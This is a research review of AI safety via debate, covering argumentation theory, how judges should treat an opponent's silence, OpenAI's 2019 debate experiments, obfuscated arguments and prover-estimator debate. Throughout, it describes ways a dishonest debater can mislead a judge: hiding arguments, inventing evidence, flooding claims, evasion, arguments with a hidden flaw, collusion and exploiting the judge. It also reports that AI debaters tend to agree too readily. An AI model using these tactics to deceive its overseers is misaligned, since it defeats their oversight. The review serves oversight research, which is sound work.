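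A debater who says nothing false can still mislead the judge by withholding an argument. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé work out when this benefits the debater. Each agent in their model has a set of arguments and wants one of them, its focal argument, to be accepted. The agents submit arguments at the same time, and grounded semantics determines which ones to accept. The procedure is strategy-proof if each agent does best by submitting all its arguments, whatever the others do.

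In general it is not. Suppose Alice has answered Bob's point about the power fault by saying that the log uses another time zone, but she also knows that an engineer switched the log to local time last month. If she reveals this, it defeats her reply, Bob's objection stands, and her claim about the update falls. If she says nothing, her claim stands. (In Rahwan and colleagues' own example, a third agent makes the reply, and hiding the flaw in it still pays.)

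They prove that agents have no reason to hide anything if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats that agent's own focal argument. One argument indirectly defeats another if an odd number of defeat links lead from the first to the second. Here there are three links. The argument about the engineer's change defeats the one about the time zone, which defeats the one about the power fault, which defeats the one about the update. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Alice had a second good reply to Bob, she could admit the flaw in her first one without hurting her case.

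AI debaters will often fail to meet this condition, because a system that is good at building a case will usually know some of its weaknesses. An opponent who knows them too may reduce the damage. If Bob also knows that the engineer changed the log, he will mention it, and Alice gains nothing by keeping quiet. Hiding an argument should therefore help a debater less when both are copies of the same model with access to the same records than when each has private knowledge. But a debater still gains by hiding a problem that only it has noticed.

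This result also assumes that an outside verifier checks whether agents have the arguments they submit, and removes any agent that made one up. Rahwan and colleagues compare this to a court discrediting a witness who commits perjury. A judge who can open the documents that debaters cite could do part of this checking. Without a verifier, the theorem needs a second condition, that no argument an agent lacks could directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. Almost every debate violates this condition. Alice, for example, could always invent an excuse for ignoring the power fault.

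Ties give debaters more reason to hide arguments. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, study the semantics that matches Pollock's 1994 rules. When two arguments defeat each other, preferred semantics allows either to be accepted, and no fixed rule can choose between them without favoring a particular agent or argument. They therefore let the judge choose at random among the acceptable sets of arguments. In one of their examples, an agent raises its chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2 by hiding an argument that doesn't even indirectly defeat its focal argument, the one it cares about. They can rule out such gains if no path of defeat links, followed in either direction, connects an agent's other arguments to its focal argument, but in that case the other arguments have no bearing on it.

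Working out which arguments to reveal can also be difficult. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) studies a game in which the players take turns and each knows some rules that the other doesn't. Deciding what to reveal in this game is as hard as any problem in NP. Maher, in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, finds that games using grounded semantics resist collusion and spying, in a sense similar to how some voting systems resist manipulation. Such results concern the hardest cases, so they offer little protection in ordinary ones. The difficulty may also hinder honest debaters just as much, since they too have to decide what to say.

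### Lying with exceptions

Sakama studies players who may argue for things they don't believe. In a courtroom example, the prosecutor says that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive, and the defense replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defense objects that it was too dark for the witness to see. An honest prosecutor has no answer and loses, but a dishonest one says that the light from the victim's apartment was on, despite knowing that it was broken. This reply succeeds unless the defense also knows that the light was broken.

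The prosecutor's trick depends on defeasible reasoning. "There was a light, so it wasn't dark" is a good argument unless the light was broken, and the prosecutor conceals that it was. Sakama proves that if neither player knows any rules with such exceptions, neither can make a dishonest claim. This holds only because the players must build their arguments from rules and facts they already have or have heard from each other. An AI debater isn't limited in this way and can, for example, invent a witness.

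Sakama also proves that an honest player wins if that player knows everything the opponent knows and more. This result doesn't cover debates between two copies of the same model with the same information, or debates in which the dishonest debater knows more. In Sakama's game, a player has an incentive to lie only when no honest reply is available, and should then stay as close to the truth as possible. The best lie has a conclusion that is true under at least one consistent way of resolving the player's beliefs, much like a provisionally defeated claim. The next best is compatible with the player's beliefs, and the worst contradicts them. A dishonest argument may therefore look much like an honest but uncertain one.

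*Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* also found in simulations that dishonest arguments affect a player's chance of winning, but could not explain the results by what the players knew at the start. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured language models' opinions on subjective questions before having them debate, and found the models more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. This could give honesty an advantage that these formal games leave out. But training debaters to win might remove that advantage, and a model can sincerely believe something false.

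### How long a debate must be for the truth to win

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask whether the winning answer is true. They consider Dung's frameworks less relevant to this question, partly because those frameworks take the arguments as given and do not connect them to a model of the world. In their own model, called feature debate, a list of features describes the world completely, and the correct answer depends on some of them. The debaters take turns until each has revealed N features. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but ignores that the debaters choose their evidence to win. A debater scores more the closer the judge's final belief is to their answer and the farther it is from their opponent's.

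If the answer depends on no more than N features, the judge will get it right, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more feature, the judge can be badly wrong. Suppose that a system is safe only if all 11 of its components work, that all of them do, and that each debater has ten turns. The honest debater can show that ten components work, while the other spends every turn on irrelevant facts. If the judge initially thought each component was almost certainly broken, they will still expect the last one to be broken and will reject the correct answer.

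Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. A second problem is unstable debates, in which one more fact could always reverse the answer. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of 11 switches are on, a judge who knows the positions of ten may still give each answer a 50% chance. A third problem is stalling, in which a dishonest debater keeps raising apparent problems that each take one or more turns to explain away, until the honest debater runs out of time.

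Debates do better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence. The judge can then add up the evidence on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means even odds. Each debater should present the strongest pieces first, and it makes no difference who speaks last. But a short debate can still mislead. Suppose Alice has two pieces of evidence of strength 3, both true and undefeated, and Bob has eight of strength 1. After two turns each, the total is 6 − 2 = 4 in Alice's favor, which makes her answer about 98% likely. With all the evidence, the total is 6 − 8 = −2, which makes her answer only about 12% likely. The judge favors Bob's answer only after he has had seven turns.

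In the model, whoever argues second has an advantage equal to the distance between the debaters' best answers. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest repeating a debate with the speaking order reversed. If the scores change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. A small change is less informative, because in the example with ten pieces of evidence, the speaking order makes no difference even though a short debate gives the wrong answer.

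Real AI debates rarely meet the conditions for the truth to win in this model. The cause of an outage may depend on thousands of lines of logs, far more than the debaters have time to reveal one by one. Debaters can also lie. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying because the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check the feature and penalize the liar. But real debates contain many claims that the judge can't check.

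Real debaters can make general claims that commit them to many details. If one debater says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat, they can narrow the dispute to the color of a single pixel. The judge then needs to check only that pixel. Kovařík and Carey think that such claims are probably critical to the success of debate, but their theorems do not cover them.

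## When an unanswered claim deserves belief

In the outage debate, Alice also claims that three other companies installed the same update that morning and that their websites went down too. Bob never mentions the other companies. If the judge treats Alice's claim as testimony, her word is a defeasible reason to believe it. Nothing in the transcript defeats that reason, so the claim is undefeated under all of Pollock's rules. But it would have the same status if Bob had never had a chance to answer, so the judge still has to work out whether his silence means anything.

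### Silence as a defeasible reason

A judge who takes Bob's silence as evidence reasons roughly like this:

1. If Alice's claim were false, Bob could have rebutted it.
2. He had cause to rebut it.
3. He did not.
4. So the claim is true.

This kind of reasoning draws a conclusion from missing evidence, and philosophers call it an argument from ignorance. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir observe in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that it has counted as a fallacy since John Locke, although scientists routinely use it. Walton argues in *Arguments from Ignorance* that it is a legitimate type of argument that people sometimes misuse. For example, a traveler who finds no 6 a.m. train in a complete timetable can reasonably conclude that there isn't one. Walton's examples of misuse include the Salem witch trials, where the accused had to disprove charges that nobody had properly supported.

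According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton thinks an argument from ignorance is reasonable when the burden of proof is in the right place. In a debate, this suggests that Alice must give the judge some reason to believe her claim before Bob's silence can count in its favor. *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance* (2019) disputes Walton's close link between these arguments and presumptions, which people accept as starting points until someone objects. It argues that the two are open to different defeaters and give the parties different rights and obligations. The distinction is useful when a debate's rules treat unanswered claims as conceded, because the judge can follow those rules in picking a winner and still doubt that the claims are true.

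The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that people are generally entitled to treat silence as acceptance, a view that Lackey (2018) sets out and then attacks in *Silence and Objecting*. Goldberg reasons that conversation is cooperative, so someone who silently rejects a claim risks misleading everyone present. Listeners may therefore assume that a silent person accepts the claim, unless the conversation wasn't cooperative or something else explains the silence better.

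Lackey replies that silence very often has an explanation other than acceptance. People save their objections for the points that matter most, because others stop listening to someone who always objects. They may lack the power or status to object safely, be shy, or belong to a culture that discourages open disagreement. Silence also has many meanings within one culture, and sometimes people are tired or busy. Lackey thinks that a defeater ought to be an exception to what normally happens, whereas these explanations are ordinary and usually invisible to the listener. Goldberg answers in *Silence Misinterpreted* that a defeasible entitlement to treat silence as acceptance can survive where oppression makes silence a poor sign of it, and that this entitlement helps explain why silencing people wrongs them. *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber 2024) describes a weaker version from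 Goldberg's 2020 book, in which listeners may assume only that the silent person does not reject the claim.

Debaters are opponents, so Goldberg's argument from cooperation does not apply to them. The judge has to rely on rivalry instead, expecting Bob to object to a false claim because exposing it helps him win. Rivalry may be a better basis than cooperation, but it depends on the rules of the debate and on Bob's abilities. Even if Bob's silence shows that he accepts a claim, the claim may be false.

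### Why a debater may say nothing

At least six explanations would undercut the inference from Bob's silence. The examples and checks below are illustrations.

| Explanation | Example | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bob could not find the error | He cannot see the other companies' records | Which records each debater could search |
| He lacked room | He used all his words on the power fault | How many claims he left unanswered |
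| He gained nothing by replying | The judge already favored his answer | Whether the claim could have changed the verdict |
| He could not make the reply convincing | The error is in a statistical method that the judge doesn't understand | Whether the judge can follow replies of this kind |
| He shared the mistake | Both debaters learned it from the same false report | Whether an unrelated model objects |
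| He was cooperating with Alice | Both debaters want the judge to blame the update | Whether a third debater with separate rewards objects |

None of these explanations is a reason to think Alice's claim is false. If Bob ran out of room, for instance, the judge still has whatever reason there was to trust Alice's word. The explanations can also be defeated. If Bob finished with 500 unused words, he did not run out of room.

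These defeaters rarely appear in the transcript. Bob hasn't mentioned the claim, and Alice has no reason to explain why his silence means little. If the judge adds the inference from silence to the argument graph but includes only defeaters that the debaters raised, the inference will nearly always remain undefeated. The judge therefore has to add what they know about the debate, such as its word limit and the records each side could search.

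Shared mistakes are a particular risk when both debaters are copies of one model. More training may not help, because both copies may keep the same false belief. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one participant worries that a critic from the judge's model family may miss the same errors as the judge. Testing critics from other families could produce different objections.

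AI debaters can have something like the timidity that Lackey describes. David Africa, a former champion debater who has run debate experiments, says in a comment on the May 2026 post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree. A model trained to be agreeable may leave a false claim unchallenged even when it has the room, the knowledge and a reason to object.

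### How much silence is worth

The strength of the inference depends on two rates. Let d be the chance that a false claim draws a rebuttal, and f the chance that a true claim does. When a claim draws none, Bayes' theorem gives

odds that it is true after the silence = odds before × (1 − f)/(1 − d).

Suppose a judge has heard 100 true claims and 100 false ones from similar debates, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Opponents rebut 90 of the false claims and leave 10 unanswered. They rebut 20 of the true claims and leave 80 unanswered. So 80 of the 90 unanswered claims, or 89%, are true. The table gives results for other rates, again starting from even odds.

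| d | f | Chance the claim is true if nobody rebuts it | Chance it is true if someone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

In the second row, silence gives the judge no evidence about the claim, because opponents are equally likely to rebut true and false claims. In the third, silence is evidence against the claim, which makes it a weak rebutting defeater. This could happen if Bob is defending the wrong answer and attacks the true claims that threaten it, while some of Alice's false claims are too intricate for him to refute.

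Silence is strong evidence only when d is high. If d = 0.5, silence raises a claim's probability from 50% to only 67%, even if true claims are never rebutted. The starting probability also matters. If a claim starts at 1%, silence raises it to only about 7% when d = 0.9 and f = 0.2. A judge should still doubt a very implausible claim even when a capable opponent ignores it.

The rates also make it easier to combine Bob's silence with Alice's assertion. Pollock treated the agreement of two witnesses as a single new reason. Similarly, the judge should ask how often a claim of this kind is true when a debater has made it and a capable opponent has not challenged it. Researchers could estimate this by planting false claims in test debates and counting how many go unanswered. A judge can't multiply the effect of several silences unless they are independent. If both debaters trust the same unreliable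 website, that alone may cause Bob to miss ten of Alice's errors.

A debater can lower d by making more claims than the opponent has room to answer. Suppose Alice makes 20 claims, half of them false, and Bob has room for four replies. With unlimited room, he would rebut 90% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. If he picks four claims at random and rebuts them at those rates, d falls to 0.9 × 4/20 = 0.18 and f to 0.2 × 4/20 = 0.04. The chance that an unanswered claim is true is then 54%, up from 50% before the debate.

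Bob will do better if he knows which claims are false. If he answers four of the false ones, then d = 0.4 and f = 0, and 10 of the 16 claims left are true, or about 63%. If only four of the 20 had been false, he could have answered them all, and every remaining claim would be true. Flooding the debate is therefore most useful to a debater with many false claims. Under Pollock's rules, the 16 unanswered claims don't combine into a stronger case, but a single false claim that looks strong may be enough to win.

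### The convention that silence concedes

In American school and college debating, a claim that a side fails to answer is called a "dropped" argument. According to the lexicographer Bryan Garner, judges treat a dropped argument as conceded, so debaters "spread", making points too quickly for the other side to answer them all in time. The usual speed is about 300 words per minute, according to the post on debate protocols.

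Some judging rules make the convention very strong. According to the *General Debate Judge Guide*, the opposing team must point out errors, and judges should treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) give the example of a team that says Britain produced a million electric cars last year. A judge who knows the number was 39,000 must not reject the argument for that reason if the opposition never attacked it.

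Other formats are less strict about silence. Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)* explains that silence generally counts as agreement in Public Forum, an American format, but that the debater still has to explain why the concession matters. In British Parliamentary debate, silence does not always count as agreement. The judging manual for that format's world universities' championship, WUDC (2023), confines judges to the material presented unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. It also tells them that the number of arguments a speaker makes does not matter in itself.

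There is a good case for the strong convention. It keeps the judge's own opinions out of the decision, which is especially valuable in AI debate because the judge knows less than the debaters. A judge who rejects an unanswered claim because it sounds wrong may be rejecting a claim that the opponent left alone because they knew it was true. The convention also gives debaters a reason to answer false claims, which can make the lack of an answer better evidence of truth and so help justify the convention. If the convention raises d from 0.5 to 0.9 while f stays at 0.2, the chance that an unanswered claim is true rises from 62% to 89%.

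But it also gives debaters a reason to rebut true claims. If f rises to 0.9 as well, silence provides no evidence. And when a debater can make more claims than the opponent has room to answer, d will stay low whatever the penalty for silence. The National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* criticizes the convention because judges decide rounds by checking which sentences have replies, even when they can't say what an unanswered argument means. It argues that this rewards sloppy and poorly reasoned debating.

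A sensible compromise is to require an argument to be adequate on its own before the judge counts an opponent's silence in its favor. In *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, Jacobs lists making such a case as one of the six obligations that debate theory places on a reasonable arguer. Under this rule, the judge could ignore Alice's claim about the other companies if she gave no source for it. If she named the companies and quoted their announcements, Bob would have something definite to answer, and his silence would be stronger evidence that her claim is true.

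The strong convention fits Irving and colleagues' 2018 protocol poorly. In that protocol, Bob may ignore 19 of Alice's claims because he has found a fatal error in the twentieth.

### Evasive debaters in 2019

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how researchers at OpenAI tried to make debate work between people in late 2019. One debater defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. Their early debates, in which the debaters took turns writing freely, did not work reliably even with capable judges who spent about an hour on each.

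Dishonest debaters could often avoid the weak part of their case. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. Sometimes every claim in a dishonest argument was true, but the argument broke the problem down in a misleading way. In those cases, presenting a better analysis was more effective than attacking the claims one by one.

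The researchers responded with a more rigid format:

1. Both debaters present short arguments at the same time.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or challenges every objection.
4. If there is a challenged objection, the next round is about that objection alone.
5. The process repeats until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge's decision about the final round settles the whole debate.

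When a debate narrows to a single claim, a debater has a whole round to answer it and a strong reason to do so, because the result depends on it. Silence is then less likely to mean that the debater lacked room or saw little reason to answer.

It also exposed a problem with ambiguous wording. In another iceberg puzzle, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does sink lower, but that doesn't show that the total displacement increases. If it means the ice and the air together, the total matters, but the air escapes instead of sinking. The dishonest debater could switch meanings to suit the latest challenge, and the honest one had only 250 characters to explain the trick. Such a claim may survive because no short reply works against both meanings.

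The proposed solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know what has happened since. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and then attacks whichever part of the argument the answer makes false. The honest debater can also ask several copies that cannot communicate the same question, and show the judge any contradiction between their answers. In the idealized theory, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes every PSPACE problem and is probably larger.

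Unlike an AI system, a person can't easily be copied. As one substitute, the researchers proposed having a teammate wait outside and answer from the earlier part of the transcript, but they had not tested this. They also worried that cross-examination might make training unstable, because a debater would have to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent's copy of the same model.

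Under the 2019 rules, if a debate ended early because neither side challenged any objection, judges were to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection after a full debate, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would probably have accepted. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong, because debaters decide whether to concede based on their chance of winning. If Alice has a 90% chance of winning by conceding an objection and an 85% chance by challenging it, she will concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

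Judges were also told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. This rule was meant to make honesty the best strategy, and how judges treat debates between two liars doesn't affect that. But a judge who wants to know whether a particular claim is true can't make that assumption, because debaters may also agree when they share a mistake or secretly cooperate.

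### Rules proposed and tested since then

Bob may also fail to reply because a claim came too late. If Alice first mentions the other companies in the last speech, Bob has no turn left, so d and f are both zero and his silence is no evidence for her claim. The post on debate protocols suggests borrowing a rule from American policy debate, which bans new arguments from the final speeches. A commenter proposes that every argument should appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new, so that a critic cannot save an old objection for the end. The commenter also suggests letting either debater give up some reward in exchange for another round. If Bob had this option and didn't use it, he can't say he had no room to reply. But he will still say nothing if he would lose more reward than he expects to gain, for example if a round takes away 0.1 points, a win is worth 1 point, and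 exposing the error would raise his chance of winning by only 5 percentage points.

The judge can also ask Bob whether he disputes the claim about the other companies. This stops him from ignoring it, but he could dispute every claim he is asked about. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains when questions put to a single AI system justify accepting its claim. A question counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. Questions that merely clarify the claim can guide later checks, but passing them adds no evidence.

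In Zhang and colleagues' example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If one of 100 requirements fails, ten different random checks will miss it 90% of the time. If ten fail, ten checks will miss them all about 33% of the time. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a person more chances to mistakenly reject a true one. In simulations where a second language model asked the questions, answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

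Random checks could make flooding less attractive. If five of Alice's 20 claims are false and the judge picks four at random to examine closely, the judge has about a 72% chance of picking at least one false claim. Alice can't steer the judge away from her weakest claims, and the selection no longer depends on Bob. The checks deter Alice only if close examination reliably exposes false claims and she loses enough when it does.

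Recent experiments are mixed on whether extra rounds and carefully designed incentives work. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* finds that selecting arguments by how well they do with a judge can lead debaters to exploit that judge's weaknesses, and that adding rounds reduces this. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studies the later protocol, in which one debater breaks up a problem and the other estimates probabilities. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into play that conveyed no information, even though the theory predicts better behavior. If what debaters say no longer depends on what is true, then which claims they leave unanswered doesn't depend on it either.

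Better rules can give Bob enough room and a reason to reply, and a precise claim to attack, but they help much less when he knows that an argument must contain an error and cannot find it. Under the 2019 format, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point out a flaw. Barnes and colleagues recognized that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument too large for either side to understand.

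## Long arguments whose error nobody can locate

The researchers who ran OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles fixed several problems by changing the rules, but could not fix one. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

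### How the problem arose

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving recalled that an honest debater facing such an argument could say only that it was "kind of mush" with a flaw somewhere. The liar would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out. Here, the honest debater's failure to do so is poor evidence that the argument has no flaw, because neither debater can find the error. In many other debates, the liar's reply would be fair.

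Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might take more computation than any real debater has. The experiments showed that people can deliberately create this situation in ordinary language.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The question is whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. Bob, who is honest, runs a standard test which shows that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. (Such tests can show that a number has factors without finding them.) Alice, who is dishonest, picks a number X and makes two claims:

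1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

Alice chooses X so that each claim is about equally likely to be false. Bob knows that at least one is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. If he picks one anyway, Alice splits that range in two, and he faces the same problem again.

Alice can also copy Bob's objection by saying that some step in his proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. If the judge follows either argument down to a small claim, one debater says the claim is true and the other says it is only probably true. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument turns out to be right, and so does almost every step in Alice's.

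Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, failing to find an error in his proof is stronger evidence of correctness than failing to find one in Alice's argument. But they could find no such difference in the physics debates, where they built obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

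Their general recipe also works in formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. She then splits each claim into two more. For A, she picks another even-odds statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". If A is true, both of these are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 claims. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about an 8% chance of finding it.

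Honest arguments are often long and need every step to be right, so a judge who refused to believe any argument of this kind would often reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about a claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may quickly see the answer to a physics problem from experience, then have to justify it to a layperson in steps that have little to do with how the expert found it. Knowing the subject well doesn't necessarily help the expert find an error in such an argument.

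One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the debater's reasons may be hard to defend. An expert who has solved many similar problems might feel that a certain approach makes a problem messy, but be unable to prove it to the judge. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

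### The paradox of the preface

Bob's objection closely resembles one that Pollock discussed in 1994. In Pollock's example, a careful author who is confident of every claim in a new book shows it to a friend who studies probability. The friend says that any book so long and so interesting almost certainly contains a mistake, so the author shouldn't believe that all the claims are true. No claim looks more likely to be mistaken than the others, so the friend concludes that the author isn't justified in believing any of them. This is the paradox of the preface, named after authors who admit in their prefaces that the book probably contains errors.

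Pollock thought accepting the friend's argument would be disastrous. Suppose colour vision is 99.9% reliable. Then at least one of 10,000 independent colour judgments is almost certain to be wrong. Every colour judgment belongs to some such set of 10,000, so the friend's reasoning would show that nobody is ever justified in believing that anything is red. The same would apply to any other slightly unreliable source of belief.

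Pollock's solution depends on how the truth of some claims affects the probability of the others. In a lottery, learning that all the other tickets have lost makes it certain that the last one has won. In a book, learning that all the other claims are true makes the last one, if anything, more likely to be true. So the statistic about books in general is a poor guide to a book in which all the other claims are true, and this undercuts the friend's inference.

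A version with only three claims shows how the 1994 rules reach this result. The argument graph contains these steps:

- Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the claims in the book, and each has its own defeasible reason.
- E says that at least one of the three is false. It rests on the statistic about books.
- Three rebutting defeaters combine E with two of the claims to attack the third. For example, if E, Q2 and Q3 are all true, then Q1 is false.
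- Three undercutting defeaters attack E. For example, if Q2 and Q3 are true, only Q1 could be wrong, and that isn't likely enough to support E.

One consistent labeling of the graph makes all three claims undefeated. The three undercutting defeaters are then undefeated too, so E is defeated, which also defeats the attacks on the individual claims.

No other labeling works. If Q1 and Q2 were both defeated, the attack on Q1 would be defeated too, because it needs Q2 as a premise. Nothing would then defeat Q1, so it would have to be undefeated. If only Q1 were defeated, Q2 and Q3 would be undefeated, and together they undercut E. Without E there is no attack on Q1, so again it would have to be undefeated. Pollock ran the example on OSCAR, which also found only one status assignment. The three claims are therefore undefeated, and the friend's general objection is defeated outright.

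Pollock concludes that the author may believe each claim in the book and also believe that the whole book is free of error. In a footnote, he adds that the probability of a falsehood in this particular book is zero, because every claim in it is warranted. This is hard to accept, because an author would be foolish to bet a house on the book having no mistakes.

### What the rules do with Bob's objection

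Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument that the update caused the outage. Each step looks right and has its own support. Bob says that arguments this long nearly always contain an error, but he can't say where it is. He is in the friend's position. If the steps don't count against one another, Pollock's rules defeat Bob's objection outright, and Alice's conclusion stands. Pollock was not writing about debate, and neither he nor Barnes and Christiano draw this consequence.

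The weakest-link rule can overrate long arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. If probabilities measure strength, the rule still rates the argument at 0.99, the strength of its weakest step.

| Number of steps | Chance that all are right | Weakest-link rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
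| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

For a 100-step argument to be 95% likely to be right, each step would have to be about 99.95% likely to be right. Few judges could distinguish a step that is 99.95% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely to be right.

If the errors were not independent, and the steps were either all right or all wrong, the chance that all were right would be 0.99. The weakest-link rule therefore gives the right number in the best case. Alice's construction in formal logic is the worst case, because each of her 128 claims is more than 99% likely to be true but the chance that they are all true is zero.

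Bob often has more than a general suspicion, since in an obfuscated argument he knows the conclusion is false. Suppose he has separate evidence against Alice's conclusion, with a strength of 0.95. Under the 1995 rule, this evidence is too weak to affect her argument, which is rated at 0.99, and her argument defeats his. Yet even without Bob's evidence, there is only a 37% chance that all the steps in her argument are correct.

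Bob wins if his evidence has a strength of 0.995. The evidence shows that at least one of Alice's steps is false, and her argument can't defeat it. Her steps then defeat one another, like the tickets in the lottery, so Bob doesn't have to name the false one. The result depends on whether his evidence is stronger than a single step of her argument, however many steps there are.

### When a debater picks the argument to win

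A defender of Pollock could reply that the careful author wrote down what seemed true, whereas Alice may have searched through thousands of possible arguments for one that the judge would accept. Perhaps 99% of the steps that look right in ordinary arguments are right, but that is weak evidence about steps that a debater has chosen in order to win. Pollock allows a more specific statistic to undercut a more general one, so knowing how Alice chose her argument could undercut the support for every step in it.

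This reply works well against ordinary lies. If researchers found that only 70% of the plausible steps in debaters' arguments were true, judges should stop relying on the 99% figure. The reply works badly against obfuscated arguments, because nearly all their steps are true. Alice chose her 128 claims to deceive the judge, but 127 of them are correct. Knowing her motive gives the judge almost no reason to doubt any particular claim, though it gives an excellent reason to doubt that all of them are true.

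A better view is that steps chosen in this way count against one another. If the judge knows that exactly one of 100 steps is false, then learning that 99 are true shows that the last is false. The argument then has the same structure as the lottery paradox, and the judge shouldn't believe all its steps. But the judge rarely knows that exactly one step is false, and under Pollock's conditions, being less than certain of it may not be enough.

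Suppose the judge thinks that there is a 90% chance that exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely to be the bad one, and a 10% chance that every step is true. Each step has a 0.9% chance of being false. If the other 99 turned out to be true, the chance that the remaining one was false would be

0.009 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 8%.

Pollock counts the general objection as undercut as long as this number is lower than the original 90% chance of an error. So Bob's objection still fails, and the judge may accept a conclusion whose supporting steps have only a 10% chance of all being true. The same thing happens in this example at any probability short of 100%.

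The reply also applies to Bob, who wants to win too. The judge would have to distrust his long arguments as much as Alice's, and many true answers would lose their support. Pollock's rules need a way to make long chains of reasoning weaker than short ones. Pollock resisted this because he wanted people to be able to reason from many uncertain premises, as engineers do. That aim is reasonable when nobody is choosing the premises to mislead, but dangerous in a debate.

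Barnes and Christiano took a stricter view, concluding that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The checks could do this because the argument is fairly small, or because its conclusion would still hold unless many of its steps were wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true. A later version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from July 2026, describes the protocol roughly as follows:

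1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that depends on how far Bob's probability favors her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
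5. The protocol compares these with his earlier probability for the main claim. If they don't fit, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the mismatch and loses when she predicted the opposite.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 5 on it.
7. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this replaces the comparison in step 5.

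Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The amounts at stake grow in each round, so that the judge's decision at the end counts for most.

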